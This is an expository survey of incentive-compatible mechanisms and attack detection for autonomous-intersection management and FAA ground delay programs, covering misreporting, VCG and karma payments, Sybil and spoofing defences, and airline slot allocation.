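Sayin, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments*, describe a version of first come, first served in which lying does pay. Two cars approach an intersection that only one can use at a time. Each driver privately knows the earliest time the car could cross and the time the driver would like to cross, and reports a single time to the manager. The manager compares the two reports. The car with the earlier reported time goes first, at exactly that time, and the other car gets

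max(its reported time, first car's time + crossing time + one time step)

If the reports are equal, the manager flips a coin. Drivers dislike crossing too early as much as crossing too late, and a large deviation bothers them disproportionately more than a small one. The law requires each car to cross at its assigned time.

Suppose a crossing takes 4 seconds, the time step is half a second, and both drivers want to cross at second 10 but could arrive much sooner. If both are honest, a coin toss decides who crosses at 10 and who crosses at 14.5. Either driver can avoid the toss by reporting 9.5 and crossing first, only half a second early. The other driver then has a reason to report 9, and so on. The undercutting stops when both report 8. One car now crosses 2 seconds early and the other 2.5 seconds late, so going first is hardly better than going second. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning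 that neither driver can gain by changing only their own report.

A driver may even report an impossible time. Suppose the second car can't arrive before 9.5. If its driver honestly reports 10, the first driver reports 9.5 and the second car crosses at 14. If the second driver bluffs with 8.5, the first driver's best reply is 8, and the second car crosses at 12.5. The bluff works because the second driver never has to meet the reported time, but it would backfire if the first driver didn't react.

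Lying can reduce the drivers' total discomfort in this model. If we measure each driver's discomfort by the square of the deviation, the total in the first example is 20.25 with honest reports and 10.25 at the equilibrium. The manager never assigns a time earlier than the one a driver requested, so it can't split the inconvenience between drivers who report honestly. But most conflicts have several equilibria, and drivers who expect different ones may not reach any of them.

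The disagreement with Dresner and Stone comes mainly from a difference in rules. Dresner and Stone's manager handles requests in the order they arrive, so a car can't move up the queue by naming an earlier time. In the model of Sayin and colleagues, the named time determines the order, and the car that loses automatically gets a later slot. A manager that chooses times for the cars, as in Levin's AIM*, may therefore give drivers a reason to lie that they wouldn't have under the simpler accept-or-reject rule.

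Whether a driver can gain by misreporting also depends on when the drivers want to cross. If two identical cars both want to cross as soon as they physically can, neither has an earlier feasible time to report, so honesty is an equilibrium. If two drivers' preferred times are further apart than one crossing takes, they have no conflict and no reason to misreport.

### A remedy without payments

Sayin and colleagues propose that drivers report both their earliest and their desired times to a mechanism that plays the game for them. The mechanism computes the equilibria, picks the one with the least total discomfort, and sends the corresponding times to the manager. They call it strategy-proof, meaning that no driver can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

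Their published rules don't support this claim. Suppose a crossing again takes 4 seconds, both cars could arrive at any time, and the drivers want to cross at 10 and 12 seconds. The mechanism assigns them 9 and 13.5. If the first driver falsely claims to want 11, it assigns 9.5 and 14, which puts that driver half a second closer to the time they actually want. The mechanism splits the inconvenience between the two drivers, so a driver can shift the compromise by exaggerating.

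Their proof relies on the revelation principle, which lets a designer replace strategic play with honest reports. But they calculate the equilibria by assuming that each driver knows the other's true times, and a mechanism that has to get those times from the drivers lacks that information.

### Paying for the delay a car causes

Payments are a more reliable remedy. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, each participant pays for the harm its presence causes the others. At an intersection, each driver declares how much a second of delay costs them. The manager lets the cars with the highest declared costs go first, and each driver pays for the delay they impose on everyone behind them.

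Suppose three cars are waiting, each needs two seconds to cross, and each second of delay costs them 5, 3 and 1 cents respectively. The manager sends them in that order.

| Cost per second | Wait | Cost of waiting | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 0 seconds | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 cents | 2 seconds | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 cent | 4 seconds | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The 5-cent car delays both of the others by two seconds, so it pays 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 8 cents. The 3-cent car delays only the 1-cent car and pays 2 cents. The last car delays nobody and pays nothing. This order is efficient, with a total waiting cost of 10 cents, compared with 26 cents for the reverse order.

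Suppose the 3-cent car declares 6 cents to get to the front. It no longer waits, but it pays 12 cents (2 × 5 + 2 × 1) for delaying each of the other cars by two seconds, so its total rises from 8 cents to 12. If it declares half a cent to avoid paying, it goes last and waits four seconds, which also costs it 12 cents. If it declares 4 cents, nothing changes, because it still goes second and pays 2 cents.

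The rule works because a driver's declaration determines the car's place in the order but not the price of that place. To overtake another car, a driver pays for two seconds of that car's time and saves two seconds of their own. Overtaking is worthwhile only if the driver's own time is worth more than the other driver's, which is exactly when it is efficient. A program that bids under such a rule doesn't need to predict its rivals' bids, but this doesn't establish that LLM agents will bid truthfully.

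The guarantee covers individual drivers, not groups. If one company owns both the 5-cent and the 3-cent car, it can have the 3-cent car declare 1.5 cents. The order stays the same, but the 5-cent car now pays 2 × 1.5 + 2 × 1 = 5 cents instead of 8. An owner with many software agents could do the same. The rule also doesn't stop a saboteur from declaring an enormous cost to hold everybody up, although it charges them for the delay.

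### When more cars keep arriving

The calculation above assumes that the manager knows about every car that will compete for the intersection, but in real traffic, new cars arrive while others wait. Suppose the 3-cent car has declared its true cost and paid its 2 cents when a car with a cost of 4 cents arrives. The new car goes first, and the 3-cent car waits four seconds instead of two. If the 3-cent car had declared 4.9 cents, it would have kept its place and still paid only 2 cents, so a driver can gain by overstating their cost when other cars may arrive later.

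*Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (Rey, Levin and Dixit, 2020) closes this loophole with a payment that also covers the delay a car will probably cause to later arrivals. Each driver declares a cost once, on reaching the front of a lane. The manager then predicts how long the car will wait and how much delay it will cause, based on how often cars arrive and what costs their drivers usually declare.

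In one example, three lanes meet, a crossing takes one second, and drivers' waiting costs are spread evenly between $5 and $10 an hour. A driver with a cost of $7 an hour competes with one higher bidder and one lower bidder. If no more cars came, the driver would wait one second. But each second there is a one-in-three chance that a new car takes the higher bidder's place, and a 60% chance that its driver also bids more than $7. The probability of waiting another second is therefore 0.2, and the expected wait is 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 seconds. The driver pays 0.45 cents, and adding the cost of the wait brings the total to 0.69 cents.

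To see why honesty pays, let v* be the driver's true cost, v the declared cost, W(v) the expected wait and P(v) the payment. The driver wants to minimise

v* × W(v) + P(v)

Declaring a slightly higher v shortens the expected wait because fewer future cars will overtake. Each second saved this way adds v to the payment and is worth v* to the driver, so the driver gains by raising v up to v* and loses by raising it further. For cars already waiting, the manager charges their declared costs, as before.

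Rey and colleagues tested the scheme by simulating a million cars at a four-lane intersection. When payments did not account for future arrivals, drivers with high costs could gain by overstating those costs. With the new payments, reporting honestly was a driver's best choice on average in almost every case.

But the forecasts have to be accurate. The researchers set the chance of a new car arriving each second at 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% in the four lanes. A simple version of the scheme, which assumed the 25% average for every lane, gave the right incentives only in the lane where that figure was correct. A version that tracked each lane separately gave the right incentives in all four, but it needed almost 0.1 seconds of computing per car. That rose to more than 10 seconds with six lanes and more than 1,000 seconds with eight, far too slow for a car about to cross. The simple version took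 less than 0.1 seconds even with eight lanes.

This guarantee is weaker than the original rule's. Honesty is best whatever the other drivers declare if the group of cars is fixed, but if new cars can arrive, it is best only on average, and only if the manager predicts the traffic correctly. The model also assumes that every crossing takes equally long, and it gives drivers stuck further back no way to pay for the car in front to move.

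### Auctions in simulated traffic

*A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (Vasirani and Ossowski, 2012) describes an auction with simpler payments, in which winners pay what they bid. Each car adds a bid to Dresner and Stone's request message. The manager collects bids for one second, then spends another second searching for the most valuable set of requests that don't conflict. A car that needs a different time can bid again, but not for less, which stops drivers from reserving a slot with a high bid and then trying to get it more cheaply.

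In half-hour simulations with up to 832 cars, drivers typically bid around 100 cents. High bidders had about 30% less delay than low bidders, but the benefit levelled off above 1,000 cents. Even a driver with unlimited money couldn't avoid all delay, because a car has to be close enough to the intersection to bid, and it may have to bid again if its arrival time changes.

In light traffic, the auction delayed the average driver about as much as first come, first served, but in heavy traffic it caused noticeably more delay, and the manager rejected up to four times as many requests. One high bid can beat several lower ones from cars that could all have crossed together. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024), which uses this auction as its case study, calls the extra delay a "social cost" that grows with the traffic.

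Drivers who pay what they bid also have a reason to bid less than a slot is worth to them. Vasirani and Ossowski rejected the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule because it requires too much computation when cars bid for combinations of space and time. They argue that low bids affect only the manager's revenue, which wasn't their main concern. This seems too optimistic, because if some drivers reduce their bids more than others, the highest bidder may no longer be the one who values the slot most.

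They also suggest pricing whole routes. Each intersection raises its price when traffic density on an approach road exceeds half the density at which that road carries the most cars, so that some drivers take another route before a jam forms. This could help with the problem Levin and colleagues described, in which an intersection runs smoothly but attracts too many cars to the road leading to it.

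In *Auction-based autonomous intersection management* (Carlino, Boyles and Stone, 2013), drivers waiting in a lane can add to the bid of the car at the front. Suppose B, at the front of one lane, bids 30 cents and G, behind it, adds 20. Their total of 50 beats the runner-up's 40. The winners pay the runner-up's total in proportion to their bids, so B pays 24 cents and G pays 16. G then has to bid again for its own crossing.

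Rey and colleagues classify this auction as one that encourages honesty among the cars already present. But the way it splits the bill gives B a reason to bid less. If B bid 21 cents instead of 30, the pair would still win, and B's share would fall to about 20.5 cents.

Carlino and colleagues simulated 30,000 drivers in each of four US cities, with budgets of up to 500 cents per trip. Software "wallets" divided each driver's remaining money equally among the intersections still to cross. They also tested "system bids", which multiply the bids for certain cars, such as those that have waited a long time or are trying to leave a full road. To separate the effect of money from that of the auction format, they ran a version in which every driver's bid counted equally. The table gives average trip times in seconds.

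| City | First come, first served | Equal bids | Auction | Auction with system bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 4,846 | 4,805 | 4,647 | 4,337 |
| Baton Rouge | 1,599 | 1,752 | 1,821 | 1,236 |
| San Francisco | 1,883 | 1,878 | 1,596 | 1,573 |
| Seattle | 4,713 | 2,926 | 2,666 | 3,488 |

The results vary widely. In Baton Rouge the plain auction made trips longer, and in Seattle the system bids undid much of the improvement. Money explains only part of these results. In Seattle, equal bids saved 87% as much time as the auction. In Baton Rouge, trips averaged 1,240 seconds with equal bids and system bids, almost the same as with the auction and system bids.

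Levin and Boyles also compared auctions with first come, first served in *Intersection auctions and reservation-based control in dynamic traffic assignment*. They reached a similar conclusion and suggest that the benefits come from the randomness of auctions. None of this tests whether payments prevent lying, because the drivers in Carlino's auctions all used the same wallet program and none tried to exploit the system.

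### Do richer drivers always go first?

Honest bidding still favors rich drivers, because a cent matters less to them than to poor drivers. Bids don't show whether a driver is rich and going shopping or poor and late for work, so "efficient" here means efficient as measured in money. Vasirani and Ossowski reply that rich drivers would contribute more to maintaining the roads. They also say that Dresner and Stone's distance limit, which holds back the cars behind a stopped one, ensures that no driver waits forever. But that limit applies within a single lane, so richer drivers on the crossing road could still keep outbidding the stopped car. Carlino and colleagues added system bids partly to prevent this, although a high enough bid can overcome them.

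Using credits instead of money is a more thorough answer. Dresner and Stone had already suggested letting drivers accept a long wait one day in exchange for a quick crossing on a more important day. Carlino and colleagues proposed giving every driver the same number of credits each week or month. But if drivers can sell their credits, the wealthy can buy more, as *CARMA* (2022) points out in a proposal for managing commuter traffic.

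Karma is a credit that nobody can trade. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) summarise the idea in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* as "If I give in now, I will be rewarded in the future." Drivers bid karma for priority, and the winners' payments go back to the drivers. In an example from *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024), a blue car in a hurry bids 6, and an orange car with 9 karma bids 3. The blue car wins and pays 6. The orange car receives 3 of that, which raises its balance to 12, so it can bid more when it is in a hurry.

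Karma doesn't make honest reporting a driver's best choice in every round. A driver has to guess what others will bid and how urgent future trips will be. Elokda and colleagues prove that a stable pattern of bidding exists, in which no driver gains by changing strategy alone. When drivers are alike and care about their future trips, the result can be efficient and fair. Differences between drivers cause problems, and the researchers address some of them by redistributing the karma differently. *CARMA* concedes that bidding is hard to put into practice and less intuitive for commuters than other policies.

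Karma is still rare in practice. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* cites food banks, which bid "shares" for donated food; the total spent is returned to them at the end of each day. Food banks are relatively easy to identify and count. Carlino and colleagues want to issue credits per driver rather than per car, because a wealthy driver could otherwise buy extra cars to collect more credits. Copying a software agent costs far less than buying a car, so a karma system for agents would have to tie each account to a person or company.

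## Who detects false data from a vehicle or from the manager?

A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the message is true. A faulty, selfish or adversarial car can report a false speed with a signature that is still valid. The same problem affects aircraft that broadcast their positions, meters that report electricity use, and LLM agents that sign statements saying their owner approved a purchase.

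Somebody therefore has to compare the message with other evidence. At an intersection, the manager can do this with cameras and road sensors, or the cars can check one another. The cars have to detect any false instructions from the manager.

### One false report at a traffic light

*Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) studies I-SIG, a traffic signal system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. Cars with radios broadcast their position and speed. From these broadcasts, I-SIG predicts when each car will reach the intersection and how long it will queue, then chooses the order and length of the green lights to minimise total delay. In tests at real intersections in Arizona and California, I-SIG cut delay by 26.6%.

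Every message to I-SIG carries a signature, and Chen and colleagues assumed that nobody could forge one. Their attacker controlled a single car, which could be parked nearby, and used its real identity. Only the reported position and speed were false. The most damaging reports increased total delay by as much as 68.1%. Since I-SIG normally reduces delay to 73.4% of its previous level, the result is

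0.734 × 1.681 ≈ 1.234

or 23.4% more delay than without the system.

One vehicle among more than 100 had that much influence because I-SIG used a simplified planning algorithm that gave a single report too much weight. The roadside computers were too slow to run the full version in time. With a fuller version and radios in every car, the attack added only 4.8% in a simulation of a real intersection.

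A faster computer doesn't solve the problem while many cars lack radios. Chen and colleagues expected that period to last 25 to 30 years. During it, I-SIG has to infer the rest of the traffic from the few cars that report, so each report has more influence on the estimate. One attacker could then almost triple the total delay. In one simulated jam, about 22% of cars spent more than 7 minutes on a trip that normally takes half a minute.

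The attack's goal was congestion, not crashes. False reports changed the signal plan, but the hardware still enforced minimum and maximum green times. A false report to a reservation manager could do more harm, because the manager uses the reported figures to decide which cars can safely pass close to each other.

Chen and colleagues suggested checking reports against sensors that an attacker can't easily control. Several of them later helped build such a check, which Shen, Wan and colleagues (2023) describe in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*. The main difficulty is that traffic cameras cover about 100 metres, while car radios reach more than 300, so an attacker can claim to be at a position beyond the cameras' range.

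The detector starts with the cars that the cameras can see and works outwards. It uses a standard traffic model in which each driver repeats the movements of the car in front, 1.0 to 1.7 seconds later and 6.0 to 9.6 metres further back. A car whose report differs greatly from the model's prediction gets a high suspicion score. The detector then recalculates the signal plan without the most suspicious cars, to see whether their reports were causing the delay.

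In simulation, it caught at least 95% of attacks with a false-positive rate of at most 7%. When every car had a radio, it caught every attack with no false positives. It works best with a few seconds of later camera footage, which shows whether the expected cars arrive. That wait is acceptable at a traffic light, where the congestion took about 18 minutes to build up, but a reservation manager may have to decide before the footage exists.

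Research on false reports still relies heavily on simulation. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) adds a library of 76 configurable attacks to a simulator of traffic and radio communication, so researchers can trace a false message from its arrival to other vehicles' reactions.

### Fake cars in the queue

A Sybil attacker can fill the manager's queue with cars that don't exist and make real cars wait behind them. Khan, Utsho and Jahan (2026), in *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks*, explain how one car can obtain several valid identities. To protect drivers' privacy, the authorities give each car a set of temporary names that nobody can link to one another. A dishonest car can use several of these names at once, collect names from other cars, or carry stolen radio units, and a signature check would accept all of these identities.

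Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, propose that the manager score each car's behaviour. It repeatedly makes four checks:

- whether the cars that should be able to see this car report seeing it;
- whether its first reported position is consistent;
- whether its reported movements are physically possible;
- whether it obeys the rules on speed, acceleration and distance.

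The manager adds up the evidence for the car (R) and against it (P), giving less weight to older evidence, and calculates

trust = R / (R + P + h)

where h is a constant that keeps a newcomer's score low until it has built up a record. In the simulations, passing a check added 0.6 to R. Failing one added between 1 and 1,000 to P, with the largest penalty for a car that its neighbours didn't see.

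Suppose h is 1 and, for simplicity, old evidence keeps its full weight. After ten rounds of passing all four checks, a car has R = 24 and a trust score of 24/25, or 0.96. If its neighbours then fail to see it once, R rises to 25.8, P jumps to 1,000 and the score drops to about 0.03. A fake car could exploit this penalty by not reporting a real car beside it, so the manager weights evidence that depends on other cars by those cars' trust scores.

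The manager uses the scores in two ways. Normally, a car keeps clear of the car just ahead of it in the queue. If that car is fake, a real car further ahead in the queue may be in the way. The manager therefore tells each car to keep clear of every car ahead of it in the queue, back to the nearest one with a score of at least 0.9. The manager can also move cars with scores of 0.1 or less down the queue.

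Ahmad and colleagues simulated traffic in which 2% to 15% of cars were fake, and found that reordering the queue shortened the real cars' trips. They also prove that cars will avoid collisions even if an attacker tries to trick two other cars into colliding. The proof assumes that the manager is honest and that attackers never try to hit another car themselves. The scheme as a whole also assumes a limit on the number of fakes.

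Khan and colleagues look for fake cars by comparing the paths that cars report. Fake cars tend to follow the same route as the car that created them, so their paths form a cluster. In simulations based on a map of Dhaka, this method found 94% to 99% of the fakes and their creators. It wrongly flagged at most about 2% of honest cars, some of which may have taken the same route. But the analysis starts only after cars have recorded their paths for some time, so it is better suited to removing an attacker from the network than to deciding whether a car may cross now.

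An earlier scheme required every identity to solve a computing puzzle at each roadside station. Khan and colleagues object that an attacker can rent enough computing power to solve many puzzles, while an honest car with a slow computer may fail. The same objection would apply if software agents had to solve puzzles. Path comparison would be hard to transfer to software agents because they don't have to occupy a place on a road.

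### What each remedy has to trust

No check works without trusting something. The choice is mostly about which part of the system an attacker is least likely to control.

| Remedy | What it must trust | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust scores | The manager, and a limit on the number of fakes | Needs time to build up a record |
| Roadside sensors | The sensors and the manager | Limited range; large gaps between cars |
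| Neighbours that watch each other | Most of the cars nearby | Attackers may travel together |
| Agreement among vehicles | A secure location unit in each car, and a limit on compromised cars | Needs enough cars to form a group |

The Arizona State design, R2IM, relies on sensors. Dedinsky's (2019) master's thesis, *R2IM*, presents an early version in which a car that requests a slot gets one only if the sensors detect it. This excludes fake cars that exist only as radio messages. The manager also leaves enough space between cars to allow for one going out of control.

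Suppose cars can travel at up to 20 metres per second and brake at 8 metres per second squared. A car at top speed needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. Once the first car is within 25 metres of the intersection, the manager assumes it can't stop in time and has to let it finish crossing. If the first car is travelling at 10 metres per second, it takes 3.7 seconds to cover those 25 metres and a 12-metre intersection. A second car that suddenly accelerated to top speed would cover 74 metres in that time. The manager therefore has to keep the second car at least 74 metres away, plus the distance it could travel before the sensors detected a problem.

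In a million simulated runs with two cars, an earlier design without sensors had 159,336 crashes when one car slowed down out of control and 38,331 when one accelerated out of control. R2IM had none in either case. But its capacity was much lower, at about one car per lane every 20 seconds, compared with one every 5 seconds. The simulation also assumed near-perfect sensors and only one uncontrolled car at a time. For a later version, ASU News reports that 20 hours of simulated traffic included 500 faults, 110 of which could have caused accidents, and no collisions.

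Researchers disagree about how far to rely on roadside equipment. Shen and colleagues consider it a cheap source of evidence because many intersections already have cameras. Ahmad and colleagues argue that sensors are too sparse to stop Sybil attacks and become less reliable with age. In *Confirmed-Location Group Membership for Intrusion-Resilient Cooperative Maneuvers*, Mendonça, Bayrami Asl and colleagues (2024) add that roadside units are expensive and that attackers can physically reach them. They propose that the vehicles agree on a crossing schedule themselves, even if some are compromised.

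Suppose that up to F of N cars are compromised and may send anything or nothing. The group can't wait for all N answers, because F cars may stay silent, so it has to decide after N − F. But the silent cars may be honest ones with slow radios, in which case F of the answers it has received are false. The honest answers outnumber them only if N − 2F is greater than F, which means that

N ≥ 3F + 1

A group of four cars can tolerate one compromised car, and a group of seven can tolerate two. Some protocols need only 2F + 1 cars to tolerate F compromised ones, because a trusted component in each car limits how the car can misbehave.

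On the road, nobody knows the total number of cars, N, in advance, and compromised cars can hide by not answering. Mendonça and colleagues therefore require the number of compromised cars, F, to be less than N/4. If 16 cars answer, up to 5 more could be hiding, because 5 is less than a quarter of the resulting total of 21. The protocol therefore prepares for 5 compromised cars.

This works only if each car contains a secure unit that keeps working after an attacker has taken over the rest of the software. The unit reports the car's true location, follows the agreed path, and stops the car before the intersection if it has no valid schedule. It also prevents Sybil attacks, because the other cars ignore vehicles that claim overlapping locations. At least F + 1 cars must also be able to see the first car leave the zone where the group forms, so that at least one honest car starts the process.

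In simulations with 8 to 16 cars, reaching agreement took less than 15% of the time it took to cross the intersection. With 16 cars, the agreement phase used about 0.6 megabits per second of radio traffic to tolerate one compromised car, 30 to tolerate five and 77 to tolerate seven. The design doesn't yet handle light traffic, when there are too few cars to form a group.

### When the manager is wrong

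A manager can give dangerous orders even if nobody has attacked it. *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers* (Gao and Liu, 2026) reports 17 flaws in the software of three controllers, two of which had been tested at real intersections. Seven of the flaws arose during ordinary operation or after a fault. The effects of the 17 flaws included green lights for conflicting traffic and a backup controller that failed to check the main one properly. Gao and Liu tested the software without the separate safety hardware in a roadside cabinet, which might have kept these errors from reaching the lights.

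Kang, Yu and colleagues, in *NWADE* (2022), propose a neighbourhood watch that covers the manager as well as the cars. They distinguish four levels of threat:

1. One vehicle disobeys its travel plan.
2. Several compromised vehicles work together.
3. An attacker controls the manager.
4. An attacker controls both the manager and several vehicles.

The manager has to publish every car's travel plan so that cars can detect contradictory orders. It groups the plans for newly arrived cars into a block, signs the block and broadcasts it to everyone at the intersection. Each block also contains a hash of the previous one, a short code that would change if anybody altered that block. A car checks the signature and the hash, then calculates whether any of the new plans would cause a collision with each other or with plans in recent blocks. If a check fails, the car treats the manager as compromised.

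A compromised manager might send a northbound and an eastbound car through the same spot at the same time. Neither car would notice if it saw only its own order, but with a shared record, both can find the conflict before they arrive. This works only if every car receives the same record, as Kang and colleagues assume. A manager that kept separate records for the two roads could still send cars into each other's path until somebody compared the records.

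The published plans also let cars check their neighbours. A car uses its cameras and other sensors to measure a nearby vehicle's position and speed. If the vehicle is too far from its plan, the car sends the manager a local report with the evidence. The manager checks with its own cameras if it has them. Otherwise, it asks other cars near the suspect and follows the majority.

If the manager confirms the threat, it broadcasts a description of the suspect and new travel plans that lead the other cars around it. These plans go into the same chain, so cars can check them for conflicts. Cars very close to the suspect use their own sensors to get away without waiting for a plan. Once the danger has passed, the manager gradually returns traffic to normal speed.

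If the manager doesn't answer a local report, the car that sent it leaves by itself and broadcasts a global report to all the other cars. A car that receives a global report about conflicting plans can check the record itself. If the report is about a distant vehicle it can't see, it leaves only after enough other cars have reported the same thing.

### Attackers who travel together

Majority voting fails when attackers outnumber honest cars in one place, even if they are rare overall. Suppose a compromised car swerves out of its lane, with one honest car and three other compromised cars nearby. The honest car reports it, the other three deny it, and the manager dismisses a true alarm by three votes to one. The attackers could also accuse an honest car and make everyone else leave.

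Kang and colleagues' main remedy is to ask a second group of cars, since attackers are unlikely to dominate both groups. But their written procedure calls for the second group only after the first has confirmed an alarm. If attackers in the first group outvote an honest witness, the manager records the witness as a possible source of false alarms instead of asking the second group. New neighbours may still catch the suspect later as it moves.

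They also argue that an attacker would struggle to control a majority of nearby cars, which would be 11 if there were 20. If each car has an independent 10% chance of being compromised and in the right place, the probability for all 11 is 0.1¹¹, or one in 100 billion. Independence is a weak assumption, because a single software flaw could let an attacker control every car of the same model at once.

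Kang and colleagues tested the system in simulation, with traffic of 20 to 120 cars a minute and up to ten compromised vehicles. When the manager was honest, the system detected every vehicle that broke its plan. When the manager was working with the attackers, the system detected more than 80% of them. The checks barely affected the number of cars that got through. Detection took less than 360 milliseconds, but a car at 80 km/h can travel up to 8 metres in that time, two-thirds of the way across the 12-metre intersection in the Arizona State simulations.

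The researchers also tested false alarms. With an honest manager, false accusations against a vehicle made cars leave unnecessarily in 5% of cases when there were ten attackers, and never when there were five or fewer. With a compromised manager, cars left unnecessarily in 9% of cases with five attackers and 14% with ten. False claims that the manager had issued conflicting plans never succeeded with any number of attackers, because each car could check the record without relying on a witness.

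The tests measured detection but not how safely cars got away afterwards. When a car no longer trusts the manager, its own software decides whether to pull over or head for the nearest safe exit. If many cars do this at once, nobody coordinates their routes.

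## How is scarce airspace shared among competing operators?

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses a ground delay program to hold flights at their origins when bad weather reduces an airport's capacity. It estimates how many planes the airport can land each hour, gives each flight an arrival slot, and works backwards:

departure time = arrival slot − expected flying time

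A two-hour flight with a 3:00 arrival slot is due to leave at 1:00. *Excess Delay from GDP* (Liu and Hansen, 2024) says it should leave within five minutes of that time. Planes already in the air and flights from distant airports are exempt from ground delay.

### The double penalty

Until 1998, the FAA assigned slots in order of each flight's most recent estimated arrival time. Airlines supplied much of the information behind those estimates, so an airline that honestly reported a delay could get a later slot.

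Suppose three airlines, A, B and C, have five flights due at five-minute intervals: B1 at 12:00, A1 at 12:05, C1 at 12:10, B2 at 12:15 and A2 at 12:20. Bad weather halves the airport's capacity, so it can land one plane every ten minutes, at 12:00, 12:10, 12:20, 12:30 and 12:40. C1 is third in line and would get 12:20.

Suppose a mechanical fault keeps C1 from arriving before 12:18. If its airline says nothing, C1 gets the 12:20 slot and can still make it. If the airline reports the fault before the FAA assigns the slots, C1 drops behind B2 and gets the 12:30 slot, so the honest report delays it by ten minutes.

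Airlines called this the double penalty, because the program added a second delay to the one the fault had caused. Schummer and Vohra (2013), in *Assignment of Arrival Slots*, quote the FAA on the result: "The airlines would simply not send in information". Evans, Egorov and Munn, in *Fairness in Decentralized Strategic Deconfliction in UTM*, add that airlines also stopped disclosing cancellations. So the FAA was planning around flights that would arrive late or not at all.

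### Ration-by-schedule and compression

The FAA and the airlines replaced this system with a two-part one. The first part, ration-by-schedule, ranks flights by their original scheduled arrival times. Nothing an airline reports on the day changes the ranking, so C1 keeps its 12:20 slot whether or not its airline reports the fault. An airline may also move its flights among its own slots, and it keeps the slot of a flight it cancels.

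Sometimes an airline has no other flight that can use the empty slot. The second part, compression, then fills the gap:

1. Take the earliest empty slot.
2. If its owner has a later flight that could use the slot, move that flight up.
3. Otherwise, move up the next flight in line that could use it, from any airline, and give the owner the slot that this flight leaves.
4. Repeat with the newly emptied slot. When no flight can use it, go on to the next gap.

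Suppose airline A cancels A1, and no flight can arrive before its scheduled time.

| Flight | Scheduled | Slot after ration-by-schedule | Slot after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 |
| A1 | 12:05 | 12:10 | Cancelled |
| C1 | 12:10 | 12:20 | 12:10 |
| B2 | 12:15 | 12:30 | 12:30 |
| A2 | 12:20 | 12:40 | 12:20 |

B1 keeps the 12:00 slot. Airline A owns the empty 12:10 slot but can't use it, because A2 can't arrive before 12:20. C1 is the next flight that can use it, so C1 moves up and A receives C1's old slot at 12:20. A2 takes that slot, B2 stays at 12:30, and the 12:40 slot is left empty. The total delay of the four remaining flights falls from 45 minutes to 15.

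A2 now lands on time instead of 20 minutes late, which rewards A for giving up a slot it couldn't use. In a sense, B2 loses out, since it was due before A2 and could also have used the 12:20 slot. Giving 12:20 to B2 and 12:30 to A2 would produce the same total delay, but A would gain less from reporting its cancellation.

Ball, Vossen and Hoffman show in *An Analysis of Resource Rationing Methods for Collaborative Decision Making* that ration-by-schedule is fair in the sense that a flight's 20-minute delay can be shortened only by giving another flight a delay of at least 20 minutes. Exemptions make the rationing less fair because airlines with few exempt flights absorb more of the delay. At Boston in early 2001, exemptions added an average of 11 minutes of delay per flight for one airline and 18 for another. The researchers calculated that counting exempt flights' slots against their airlines'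 shares would have cut these added delays to 2 and 5 minutes.

### Measured results

*Analysis of the Impact of Collaborative Ground Delay Programs* (Jensen, 1999) covers the first nine months of 1998, when the new system was on trial at San Francisco, Newark, LaGuardia and St. Louis. The programs there initially assigned 83,151 hours of delay to 42,788 flights. Airlines recovered 9.3% of those hours by rearranging and cancelling their own flights, and compression recovered another 5.6%, or about 6.5 minutes per flight.

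Airlines could already rearrange their flights under the old system, so the 5.6% is the better measure of what the reform added. Jensen compared the final delays with those first assigned, not with those the old system would have produced, so the figure excludes any benefit from more honest reports. Schummer and Vohra cite an estimate that the improvements saved $65 million a year in 1998 and 1999, when weather delays cost airlines billions.

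Even with better incentives, the FAA's programs for holding flights on the ground were imprecise. Liu and Hansen examined 1,210 programs at 33 US airports in 2019. They estimated when each flight would have landed if it had not been held, and found that the programs made flights an average of 35.4 minutes later than necessary. The causes included landing rates that the FAA had to revise and flights that took more or less time than planned to leave the gate and taxi. Some of this extra delay made flying safer, because without the programs more planes would have had to circle.

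### Which misreports still pay

Schummer and Vohra prove that an airline can't gain under compression by misreporting when its flights could arrive. A misreport may change nothing. If it does change something, naming too late a time makes the flight miss a slot it could have used, and naming too early a time gives it a slot it can't reach.

But an airline can gain by keeping a slot it can't use. Suppose airlines A, B and C have each cancelled a flight, leaving A with an empty slot at 12:00, B with one at 12:10 and C with one at 12:20. Four other flights remain.

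| Flight | Current slot | Earliest possible arrival | New slot if A releases 12:00 | New slot if A keeps 12:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 12:30 | 12:10 | 12:10 | 12:20 |
| A1 | 12:40 | 12:30 | 12:40 | 12:30 |
| B1 | 12:50 | 12:30 | 12:30 | 12:40 |
| B2 | 1:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:10 |

If A releases its slot, B2 takes it. C1 then moves into B's 12:10 slot. B receives C1's old 12:30 slot and uses it for B1, but A1 gains nothing.

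If A pretends its cancelled flight is still coming, B2 takes B's slot at 12:10 and C1 takes C's slot at 12:20. C owns the 12:30 slot but has no flight left to put in it, so it goes to the next flight in line, A1. A gains ten minutes, each of the other three flights loses ten, and the 12:00 slot goes unused.

US officials worried about this before the reform. In a 1996 memo, the Department of Transportation asked whether the system could detect an airline holding on to a slot, and raised the possibility of dummy flights. Kellogg Insight's *Which Plane Lands Last* says that compression doesn't prevent the trick, but that other airlines or the FAA would probably expose and punish it. The airline would also need to know a lot about its rivals' flights to predict when the trick would benefit it.

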